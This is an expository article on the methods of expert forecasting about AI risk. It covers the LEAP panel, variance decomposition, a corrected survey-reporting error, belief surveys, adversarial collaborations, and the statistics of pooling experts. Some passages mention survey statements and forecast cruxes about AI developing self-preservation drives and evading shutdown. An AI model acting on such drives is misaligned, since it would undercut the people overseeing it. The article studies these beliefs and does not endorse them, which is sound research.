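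Answer format can matter far more for very small probabilities. In another 2023 survey, by the Forecasting Research Institute, members of the public gave human extinction by 2100 a median probability of 5% when they answered in percentages. When the survey asked for odds of "1 in X" and gave examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

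### How LEAP asks for uncertainty

The same institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has collected forecasts roughly monthly since June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report the first three waves in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. A total of 339 experts completed at least one wave: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The surveys also went to 60 "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts, and 1,400 members of the public.

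People with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, made up 14% of the experts invited but 28% of those who responded. Staff of leading AI labs made up 18% of those invited and 8% of those who responded. Weighting the answers to match the invited group barely changed the results, although weighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded.

LEAP gives respondents background data and detailed rules for resolving each question, and pays prizes for accuracy. Still, so many people misinterpreted a question about AI use in school lessons that the researchers dropped it.

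For most continuous quantities, experts give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 50th is their central forecast. An expert whose 25th percentile is 9% sees a one-in-four chance that the true figure will be below 9%. For one question, experts forecast the share of US work hours that generative AI would assist in 2030. The median central forecast was 18%, and the middle half of central forecasts ran from 9% to 30%. The median 25th percentile was 9% and the median 75th percentile was 28%, so a typical expert's own range was nearly as wide as the range across the panel.

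### Dividing the spread into uncertainty and disagreement

Murphy and colleagues turned this comparison into a single figure. They fitted a probability distribution to each expert's percentiles and mixed the distributions together. To see how the mixture works, imagine picking an expert at random and then drawing a value *Y* from that expert's distribution. If expert *i*'s distribution has mean *m*ᵢ and variance *s*ᵢ², and *m* is the average of all the experts' means, then the expected squared distance of *Y* from *m* is

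$$E[(Y-m)^2 \mid i] = s_i^2 + (m_i - m)^2$$

There is no cross term because draws from an expert's distribution fall above and below that expert's own mean by equal amounts on average. Averaging over *n* experts gives

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (m_i - m)^2$$

The first term is uncertainty within experts and the second is disagreement between them. Suppose one expert expects 10%, with a standard deviation of 6 points, and another expects 20%, with a standard deviation of 4. The uncertainty term is (36 + 16)/2 = 26. Both means are 5 points from the average of 15, so the disagreement term is 25, or 49% of the total.

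Across all the LEAP questions that allowed experts to express uncertainty, 49% of the variation was within experts and 51% was between them. This split is approximate because it depends on the shape of the fitted distributions, and the 25th and 75th percentiles don't show how an expert's probability is distributed outside that range. With the same quartiles, a Laplace distribution, which has fatter tails than a normal one, has 1.9 times the variance. If normal distributions gave an even split, Laplace distributions would give 65% within experts and only 35% between them.

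The share of variance between experts can also fall while their disagreement grows. For work hours assisted by AI, the share rose only from 35% for 2025 to 47% for 2030, but the total standard deviation rose from 5.7 points to 22, so the standard deviation of the experts' means went from about 3 points to about 15. If the experts' own uncertainty had grown a little faster, the share would have fallen even though they were several times further apart.

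Economists have used a similar split for much longer. *Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement* expresses uncertainty about the economy as disagreement among forecasters plus the variability they expect from future shocks. How well disagreement alone measures uncertainty therefore depends on how stable conditions are and how far ahead people are forecasting. For AI, it is doubtful that conditions are stable, and the forecasts often look far ahead.

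### Why the share between experts is not an ICC

An intraclass correlation (ICC) and LEAP's figure are both shares of variance, but an ICC has the variance between the things rated in its numerator. LEAP's calculation covers one question at a time, so it contains no such variance. Suppose two experts forecast three percentages:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 10 | 40 | 70 |
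| Expert B | 20 | 50 | 80 |

The ICC for consistency is 1 and the ICC for absolute agreement is 0.95. If both experts attach a standard deviation of 5 points to every forecast, half of the variance on each question comes from the difference between their forecasts. If they attach 15 points, that share falls to 10%, although their central forecasts and both ICCs stay the same.

LEAP's figure of 51% for the share of variation between experts most resembles an intraclass correlation (ICC) that treats the experts as the things being rated, so a high value means that they differ. It doesn't imply that the forecasts have a reliability of 0.49. LEAP also bases the variation within each expert on that expert's stated uncertainty, whereas an ICC would need repeated measurements, so a panel that became more confident without changing its central forecasts would appear more divided.

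An ordinary ICC for LEAP would require several questions with answers on a common scale, and it could be high merely because the quantities being forecast were far apart. For example, the median expert expected that in 2030 AI would use 7% of US electricity and score 75% on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark.

### What economists disagree about

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to economic forecasts. Of the 4,866 experts invited, 147 finished the survey, which took eight hours on average. The final sample had 69 economists and 52 people from AI companies and policy organisations. Respondents gave 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for several economic outcomes, once for their overall view and once assuming "rapid" AI progress, in which systems surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

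| Outcome | Variance between economists, 2030 | Variance between economists, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 16% | 20% |
| Labour force participation | 12% | 40% |
| Median household income | 7% | 32% |
| Unemployment | 16% | 25% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% | 14% | 19% |

All these shares are below LEAP's 51%, but this doesn't establish that economists agree more than the LEAP panel does. GDP and unemployment have long published histories, which the economists' survey displayed prominently, and Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied on them too heavily. The two surveys also asked for different percentiles. The analysis of the economists' forecasts excluded respondents whose answers implied an impossible distribution, up to 21% of respondents per question.

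Karger and colleagues then split the variance again to find out whether economists disagree about AI progress or about its effects. For GDP growth in 2030, differences in the growth economists expected within the same scenario made up 16.1% of the variance, and differences in the probabilities they gave the scenarios made up 0.3%. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy.

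This conclusion depends on economists picturing the same thing when they read a scenario. If one imagined excellent robots and another imagined excellent software and clumsy robots, the resulting difference between their growth forecasts would be miscounted as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster cognitive progress and slower robotics.

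The analysis also merged the "slow" and "moderate" scenarios, although economists disagreed most about how likely the slow one was. The middle half of their probabilities ran from 17% to 60%. But the median growth forecasts for slow and moderate progress were only 0.6 percentage points apart. By a rough calculation, separating the two scenarios would reclassify less than 2% of the variance as disagreement about AI progress, so the conclusion would hold for 2030 growth.

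### Asking the same experts again

In February 2026, LEAP gave its panel a shorter version of the economists' survey. The median LEAP economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% probability, compared with 10% in the original study, while the growth forecasts for that scenario were similar (3.0% and 3.3%). The original survey had started in October 2025, so the higher probability could reflect AI news since then or differences between the samples.

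When the same people answer a question twice, a change in their average can't be due to a change in who responded. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from the eighth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeated a question from the first wave in April and May 2026. Panellists assigned probabilities to different levels of impact that AI might have on society by 2040. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

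Individual forecasts moved more than these averages suggest. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one. News that pointed to a larger impact would not explain why so many lowered their forecasts, unless they read it very differently from their colleagues. Some of the movement may be inconsistency, in which case part of the disagreement in any single wave is noise. Repeating the question after a week or two, before much had happened, would give a better estimate of how much is noise.

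### A share of the panel reported as a probability

LEAP's first wave also used slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030. Respondents estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the state of AI. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the first version of the paper reported as a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble that scenario.

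Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the problem. The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, then showed that three different questions had been mixed up:

1. How likely is rapid progress?
2. How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
3. What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

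The survey asked the third, a footnote described the second and the main text reported an answer to the first.

In titotal's example, an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. The expert also thinks the panel has a 90% chance of picking "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The expert's answer to the second question, how likely the panel is to pick "rapid", is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

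For the third question, suppose 90% of panellists would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid and 20% would choose it otherwise. The expected share is again 36%, which is the best answer if the survey scores forecasts by squared error, as LEAP does. If it scored them by absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two outcomes. With the same 90% and 20% shares, an expert who answered 23% to LEAP's actual question would believe that rapid progress was about 4% likely.

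Respondents probably interpreted the question in different ways. The scenario descriptions made it three and a half pages long, and it didn't end with a reminder of what to estimate. One superforecaster, David Mathers, said that he had misread it. The published average may therefore combine probabilities from some people with expected shares from others, and we can't tell from the answers alone which kind each person gave.

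The researchers chose the indirect wording because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas the panel's votes can be counted and used to score forecasts. They also argued that the panel's collective judgement is more trustworthy than any one expert's. titotal accepted the case for scorable questions, but recommended first asking experts directly for the probability of each scenario. Someone who expects half the panel to choose "rapid" may think that rapid progress is likely or that the panel will answer at random.

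The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the paper, which now says the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It made the same correction to *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel. Ezra Karger, one of the paper's authors, said the error had no large effect on the five main findings, and titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the other results. The error affected one of 18 questions, though that question was one of the few about AI progress in general.

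The scenarios could also be read in different ways. Bouchard objected that even the slow scenario required a lot of progress by 2030, while a member of the LEAP team said some people believed it had already happened.

A later LEAP question avoids the confusion between probabilities and shares by asking for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of panellists will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The median expert's answer was 80%. Answers still depend both on what experts believe about AI and on what they believe about the panel. The institute's post also defines AGI in two ways. The main text requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. A footnote sets a higher standard of performance, requiring AI to outperform the best humans on the vast majority of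 non-physical work tasks.

### Nine experts and a stated baseline

Response-process evidence is evidence about how people arrive at their answers. Mathers's admission is an example, but most misreadings go unreported. Researchers can sometimes detect them by giving experts information that should affect their answers and checking whether it does.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a study led by the organisation SaferAI, asked 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate how AI would change ransomware attacks on small companies, and nine agreed. The risk model included the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success at each step and the damage per attack. For each factor, the experts received a baseline value that assumed attackers get no real benefit from AI. They then estimated the value if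 attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular cybersecurity test problem, for each of five problems of increasing difficulty. With ten factors, a complete set would have been 50 estimates, but the researchers skipped factors with a baseline probability of at least 85%.

One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline. Taken literally, this means that attackers would do much worse with AI than without it, but Murray and colleagues think the expert probably ignored the baseline. Another expert gave identical values for all five problems on one factor. This expert may have been careless, or may have thought that the technical skills involved had no bearing on that factor. Reading the expert's written reasons would be the best way to find out. Even the answers that rose with difficulty are weaker evidence of careful reading than they seem, because the experts saw all the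 problems together and may have felt that their estimates ought to increase.

With nine experts, one misreading can noticeably change the mean. If eight estimate 300 attackers and the ninth overlooks a baseline of 150 and estimates 50, the mean falls from 300 to 272. An ICC would count the ninth answer as disagreement about the risk, although the expert may only have missed the baseline.

The experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities. The variation in quantities also grew as the test problems became harder, while the variation in probabilities stayed about the same. Murray and colleagues point out that this could be due to the scales. If an attack step already succeeds 60% of the time, AI can't double that rate, but it could multiply the number of attackers by ten. The greater agreement on probabilities is therefore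 weak evidence that experts understand them better. A fairer comparison would use scales without an upper limit, such as log odds for probabilities and the logarithm of the value for quantities.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guess was further from the group's mean. The correlation averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.80 between experts. They treat a high value as a sign that an expert takes disagreement with colleagues into account. But if the calculation mixed dollars, counts and probabilities without rescaling them, the units alone would produce some correlation, because both the ranges and the distances from the mean are larger for damage in dollars than for a probability.

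### A protocol for catching mistakes

The study followed the IDEA protocol, whose name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe it as a modified Delphi method that researchers have used in fields such as environmental risk and political science. In the cybersecurity study, it worked as follows:

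1. **Investigate:** Each expert worked alone and wrote down a reason for each estimate. The estimate had four parts: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them.
2. **Discuss:** The experts met online to go through one another's estimates and reasons. Superforecasters led the discussion.
3. **Estimate:** Each expert privately gave a second and final set of answers.
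4. **Aggregate:** The researchers fitted a distribution to each expert's final answers and combined the distributions by simulation.

Asking experts how confident they are in their ranges keeps researchers from assuming that identical ranges reflect the same uncertainty. Two experts might both give a range of 10 to 50, one with 60% confidence and the other with 90%. If their beliefs follow normal distributions centred on 30, the first has a standard deviation of about 24 and the second about 12. Letting experts choose their own level of confidence is also meant to reduce the biases that arise when people try to produce an interval for a fixed level, such as 90%.

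The written reasons and the discussion are the main safeguards against misreadings. An expert who has overlooked a baseline may realise it when a colleague asks why the estimate is so low, and can then correct it privately. But a group whose members each give dozens of estimates can't examine every one. Recording why each answer changed would help to distinguish corrected mistakes from conformity to the group, which can affect any Delphi study.

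Software can catch some errors more easily, before anyone has seen the group's answers. It could flag any estimate below the baseline, or five identical answers in a row, and ask the expert to confirm or explain them. Karger and colleagues made similar checks in the economists' study. They checked that each person's scenario probabilities added up to one and that forecasts for the scenarios were consistent with the overall forecast, then contacted people whose answers failed a check and let them revise. These revisions changed the group forecasts little, although the checks would not have caught someone who misunderstood a question but gave consistent answers.

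## What divides experts on AI risk

Checking for misread questions removes only part of the disagreement between experts. People who understand a question may still disagree about how AI will develop, what it will cause or which outcomes matter most. To find the main source of division, researchers have surveyed AI experts about their beliefs, had opposing groups argue for eight weeks, and analysed what podcast guests said about AI.

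### Nine statements about AI

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey that received 111 responses from 1,090 people invited. Most of those invited had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field based the statements on objections to AI safety that came up in 42 interviews with AI researchers. In the survey, "AGI" meant AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

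| Statement (shortened) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| 2. The welfare of some AIs may matter morally | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| 3. Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| 4. Future AIs will be tools without goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| 5. Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
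| 6. We can always turn off badly behaved AIs | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| 7. Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| 8. Safety work often wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| 9. Technical researchers should worry about catastrophe | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The first column represents very few people. The published percentages for respondents' careers are consistent with 86 answers, eight of them from safety researchers. The safety researchers' mean ratings are all multiples of one-seventh, so apparently only seven of the eight rated the statements. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study, and may have picked up similar views there.

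Seven safety researchers are enough to show a large difference from the academics. On whether catastrophic risks are overstated, the safety researchers averaged 1.70 points lower, or about 3.6 standard errors. On self-preservation drives, the gap was 0.36 points, less than one standard error, so we can't tell whether the two groups differ on that question.

Field then correlated the statements across respondents and drew a network linking statements that correlated at 0.25 or more. From this and other patterns in the answers, Field concluded that experts hold two distinct worldviews. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to agree with statements 4, 5 and 6, while those who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" tend to agree with 7 and 9.

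### One dimension or two groups

These correlations show which beliefs go together, but they don't show that the people who hold them form two groups. Suppose every respondent has some level of concern about AI, *T*, with a variance of 1, and each answer reflects that concern with weight *w*, plus independent error. If the answers are also scaled to have a variance of 1, the correlation between two statements is

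$$r_{12} = w_1 w_2 \,\text{Var}(T) = w_1 w_2$$

If the worried statements have weights of 0.5 and the dismissive ones have weights of −0.5, every correlation is 0.25 or −0.25. The formula depends on the variance of *T* but not on the shape of its distribution. Concern could follow a normal distribution, with most people near the middle, or half the respondents could be at −1 and half at +1. The variance is 1 either way, so the network would look the same.

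Field's results suggest that many people hold a mixture of the two views. Of the respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both, although Field assigns the two statements to opposite worldviews. A person can consistently think that a risk is exaggerated but still deserves attention. We would expect such answers if many people were near the middle of a single dimension, but two groups whose members answered inconsistently could also produce them.

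Adding up each person's answers and looking for two peaks would not settle whether experts fall into two groups. If concern were split between −1 and +1, the combined score from five statements would have two peaks, but the dip between them would be only about 16% deep and could easily go undetected in a sample of 111.

A better test is to fit competing models to the individual answers. In a latent-class model with two groups, group membership explains all the correlation between statements, so answers should be unrelated within each group. In a one-factor model, respondents vary along a continuous dimension, so even among the more worried half, those who agree with one worried statement should be more likely to agree with another. A factor mixture model allows for groups whose members also vary in their level of concern. The analyst could compare the models by how well each predicts the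 answers of people left out of the fitting.

The comparison has to include the one-factor model. A one-class model assumes that answers to different statements are uncorrelated, so two classes would fit better than one even if concern were continuous. The survey, with 111 people, is also rather small for this test. With nine five-point statements, the two-class model has 73 parameters and a standard one-factor model for ordered answers has 45. Merging the five answers into three would reduce these to 37 and 27, which is more realistic for a sample this size.

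Neither model would cover all of the experts' disagreements. Views on the moral status of AIs correlated only weakly with the other beliefs, so an expert's position on catastrophic risk does little to predict their position on AI welfare.

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with its premises. People who knew more about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all seek things like resources and self-preservation, were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, or about 5% of the variance, and people who are already worried may read more about safety. Respondents also read one of four short passages, assigned at random, and their views hardly changed, though a few minutes of reading is a weak test.

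### Eight weeks of argument

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists were more pessimistic about AI than superforecasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion didn't materially change either side's views. Some readers suspected that participants hadn't engaged enough with one another's arguments, so the Forecasting Research Institute brought together a smaller group in April and May 2023.

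*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports the follow-up, an adversarial collaboration in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. They also recruited 11 concerned participants whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

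The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, while the concerned group spent 31. The two groups debated on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks, in which each person had to summarise the other's position. The main forecast was the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

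| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The arguments caused little of even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said this was because of how policymakers and the public had responded to AI that spring, after the release of GPT-4.

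Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap either. In a survey at the end, each group described the other's best arguments well. This also weakens the case that unfamiliarity causes scepticism, at least for people willing to spend 80 hours on the subject.

The organisers deliberately recruited from the two ends of the range, so the gap between the medians is not evidence that experts in general form two groups. Even so, the final forecasts of the highest sceptic and the lowest concerned participant were only 0.4 of a percentage point apart. Measured as a ratio, the spread among the sceptics was also wider than the gap between the medians. The sceptics' highest forecast was 20,000 times their lowest, while the concerned median was about 170 times the sceptical one.

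### Near-term events and the long run

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's forecasts of catastrophe. Participants gave quick forecasts for 33 of them, then spent about an hour on each of four more rigorous questions developed from the most promising ones. For each crux that would resolve by 2030, they estimated how likely the event in question was and how high they would consider the long-term risk if it happened.

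The crux expected to narrow the gap most was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. For a typical pair, the gap in forecasts of catastrophe was 22.7 percentage points, which would widen to about 30 if the testers found these abilities and narrow to about 19 if they didn't. The expected reduction was only about one point, or 5% of the gap.

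The groups disagreed about the near term, sometimes strongly. The concerned group gave an 80% chance that the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment by 2030, compared with 10% for the sceptics. But learning the answers to such near-term questions would not resolve most of their disagreement about catastrophe. This is partly because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, so few questions will look important to that person. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about one event at a time, and several surprises together might have a larger effect.

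The long-term forecasts come closer to explaining the gap. Both groups expected AI to outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. They disagreed about what would follow and how soon. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

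The groups also estimated the chance of a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in wellbeing.

| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any time in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

(These are medians, so the periods need not add up to the total.) The totals look fairly similar, but averaging them would hide most of the disagreement. The concerned group expected any disaster to come within decades, while the sceptics thought it more likely after 2200.

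Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two groups reached these forecasts from different starting points. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments, and pointed out that the arrival of humans had driven many less intelligent species extinct. Both groups gave a 5% chance that, by 2030, most careful thinkers would accept a theoretical solution to aligning AI with human values. If that happened, the concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe would fall from 25% to 2%, while the sceptics' would stay at 0.1%.

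### Coding arguments from a podcast

Adversarial collaborations are slow and need willing participants. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, instead used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast said about AI from 2018 to 2026. The models summarised each guest's views and broke the arguments into conclusions and supporting premises, including some the guest had left unstated. They then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and looked for premises that couldn't both be true.

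At each stage, one DeepSeek model and one Claude model answered independently, and GPT-4.1 compared their answers and made the final decision. The models examined 9,182 pairs of arguments about existential risk and classified the conclusions as incompatible in 82% of them. They also labeled some disagreements as "roots", meaning they would remain even if another disagreement were settled.

| Type | What the speakers disagree about | Share of root disagreements | Share of premises |
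|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | What leads to what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | What will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | What is or was the case | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative | What is good or bad | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definitional | What a term covers | About 4% | About 5.5% |

The definitional figures are what remains after subtracting the others. Causal claims and forecasts made up about two thirds of root disagreements but only about two fifths of premises. Factual claims were common but rarely disputed. Koçak and colleagues conclude that optimists and pessimists mostly disagree about how AI will develop and what it will do.

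These percentages depend on the models sorting disagreements correctly, and the human checks didn't test that step. Two doctoral students extracted arguments from 30 of the summaries, then reviewed the models' versions. They accepted 196 of 200 without reservation and found no invented content. This is good evidence that the models extracted arguments accurately from the summaries, but it doesn't show that human coders would classify the disagreements the same way. Koçak and colleagues report how often the models agreed with one another, but models can make the same mistakes.

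One of their examples shows how hard the classification can be. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, argued that the risks are manageable, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligent AI. The models found three root disagreements:

- whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up (forecast)
- whether good AIs could stop rogue ones before the damage became permanent (causal)
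- whether the historical pattern of countermeasures following new technologies applies to irreversible disasters (factual)

The third could just as well be a forecast or a causal claim. A coder might also read it as a definitional disagreement, since "manageable" is a much lower standard than "guaranteed for ever".

To check the categories, two or more people should independently classify a sample of disagreements and calculate Cohen's kappa, which suits unordered categories. If two people used the categories in the published proportions, they would agree about 28% of the time by chance, so 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.72. The type of error would also matter, because labelling differences in values or definitions as causal would undermine the main conclusion, while confusing causal claims with forecasts would not.

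Speakers often leave their values unstated, which could make disagreements about values hard to find. Koçak and colleagues reply that their models recover unstated premises, and that the adversarial collaboration also found little moral conflict. The second point is weaker than it sounds because participants in that project were mainly estimating the probability of a catastrophe, and people with very different values can agree or disagree about a probability. Values influence severity ratings much more.

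The kind of disagreement also varied by topic. In arguments about jobs, forecasts made up 47.8% of root disagreements. In arguments about AI and human relationships, a third of all disagreements were evaluative, but with only 65 opposing conclusions, this was not significantly more than the share of evaluative premises would predict. A panel that rates two dozen risks may therefore disagree for different reasons on different risks.

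### What each division means for pooling

When experts use **different definitions**, organisers should reword the question before anyone pools the answers. This problem isn't minor for surveys, despite the 4% figure for existential risk, because survey respondents usually have to guess what the researchers meant, whereas podcast guests have hours to explain what they mean. Small changes in wording have moved forecasts by decades. Organisers can ask a few experts what they pictured, then rewrite the question and ask it again.

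**Different causal models** call for conditional questions, which divide a forecast into steps. In the adversarial collaboration, the two groups gave powerful AI nearly the same chance of arriving by 2100. If a catastrophe requires such AI, dividing each group's final median forecast of catastrophe by that chance gives the risk once powerful AI exists, which is about 23% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the sceptics. Almost all of the gap is therefore in the second step, whether powerful AI would lead to catastrophe. The average for the first step describes both groups well, and the organisers can divide the second step further by asking whether AI would develop dangerous goals and whether people could stop it.

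Conditional questions need careful wording. "How likely is catastrophe if governments regulate AI?" could be about the effect of regulation, or about what the world must be like if governments have decided to regulate. Experts may also draw opposite conclusions from the same condition. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a year of global economic growth above 15%, ten participants thought it would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight a lower one and four no change. Each of the study's two groups included people who expected a higher risk and people who expected a lower one, so reporting the groups separately would not have revealed the split.

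Conditional questions may not help when experts disagree about what counts as evidence. Pooling the 22 participants' forecasts of catastrophe would give a mean of about 12% and a median of about 2.2%. Both figures depend on the organisers' decision to recruit equal numbers from each side. Readers would learn more from the two groups' separate forecasts and reasons than from either average.

**Different values** are a reason to report ratings separately. In Field's survey, 57% of respondents agreed that the welfare of some AIs may matter morally, 21% disagreed and the rest were neutral. Two experts could expect the same treatment of AI systems and still rate the risk to AI welfare 5 and 1. Publishing separate ratings for people who accept and reject the moral claim would show how much of the difference comes from values. For harms to humans, researchers could ask experts for expected deaths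 and financial losses in their own units, and ask separately how much weight each should have.

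## Whether agreement makes a pooled judgement more accurate

Even when a report gives each camp's ratings separately, many readers will want a single pooled number. Psychometrics and forecasting research seem to give opposite advice about when to trust that number. A psychometrician will take a strong correlation between experts' ratings as a sign that the average is reliable, while a forecasting researcher may worry that the experts are making the same mistakes, which averaging can't remove.

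### Shared truth and shared error

The conflict disappears once we separate two sources of correlation. Suppose expert *i*'s judgement of item *j* is the truth plus an error:

$$x_{ij} = y_j + e_{ij}$$

Here *y* is what is actually the case, whereas *T* in earlier sections was whatever the experts' scores had in common. If errors are unrelated to the truth, the covariance between two experts across items is

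$$\text{Cov}(x_1, x_2) = \text{Var}(y) + \text{Cov}(e_1, e_2)$$

Psychometricians hope that the correlation comes from Var(*y*), the real differences between items. Forecasting researchers want the covariance between errors to be small. A rating matrix shows only the total, so very different panels can look the same. Here are two invented panels of 30 experts:

| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
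| Variance from the truth | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Variance from error that all experts share | 0 | 0.4 |
| Variance from each expert's own error | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Correlation between two experts | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Cronbach's alpha | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Correlation of the panel's mean with the truth | 0.99 | 0.57 |

Factor analysis would find a single dominant factor in both panels. To show that the second panel's factor is mostly error, a researcher would need known outcomes or outside information about where the experts got their beliefs.

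### How many independent experts a panel is worth

Suppose *k* experts are equally accurate. Their errors average zero, have variance σ² and correlate at ρ. The variance of the sum of their errors contains *k* variances and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances, so the variance of the average is

$$\text{Var}(\bar{e}) = \frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2}{k^2} = \sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right]$$

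Adding experts shrinks (1 − ρ)/*k* but has no effect on ρ. An average of *n* independent experts would have a variance of σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the panel is worth:

$$n = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

| Error correlation | 10 experts | 100 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

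Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out this equivalence between many dependent sources and a few independent ones in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, and showed that the value of each added source can fall very quickly. With an error correlation of 0.3, a second expert raises the equivalent number of independent experts from 1 to 1.5, while an eleventh raises it from 2.70 to 2.75. The Spearman–Brown formula has the same denominator, but it uses the correlation between ratings, not errors, and a higher correlation makes the average more reliable.

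Recruiting experts with different sources of error helps more than recruiting many similar ones. If ten experts come from two equally accurate groups of five, with errors that correlate at 0.3 within each group and at zero between groups, their pooled judgement is as accurate as that of 4.5 independent experts. It is also more accurate than the pooled judgement of 100 experts from a single group.

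Feedback can make experts' errors more correlated. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober et al., 2014) cites earlier research in which people who saw one another's predictions gave more similar answers, and the crowd could perform worse. A Delphi panel may therefore agree more after each round while becoming equivalent to a smaller number of independent experts.

### What the spread of judgements contributes

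For a single question with true answer *y*, let *m* be the mean of the experts' judgements. Each expert's error is (*x*ᵢ − *m*) + (*m* − *y*). Squaring this and averaging over the panel removes the cross term, because the deviations from *m* add up to zero. Rearranging gives

$$(m-y)^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i (x_i-y)^2 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i (x_i-m)^2$$

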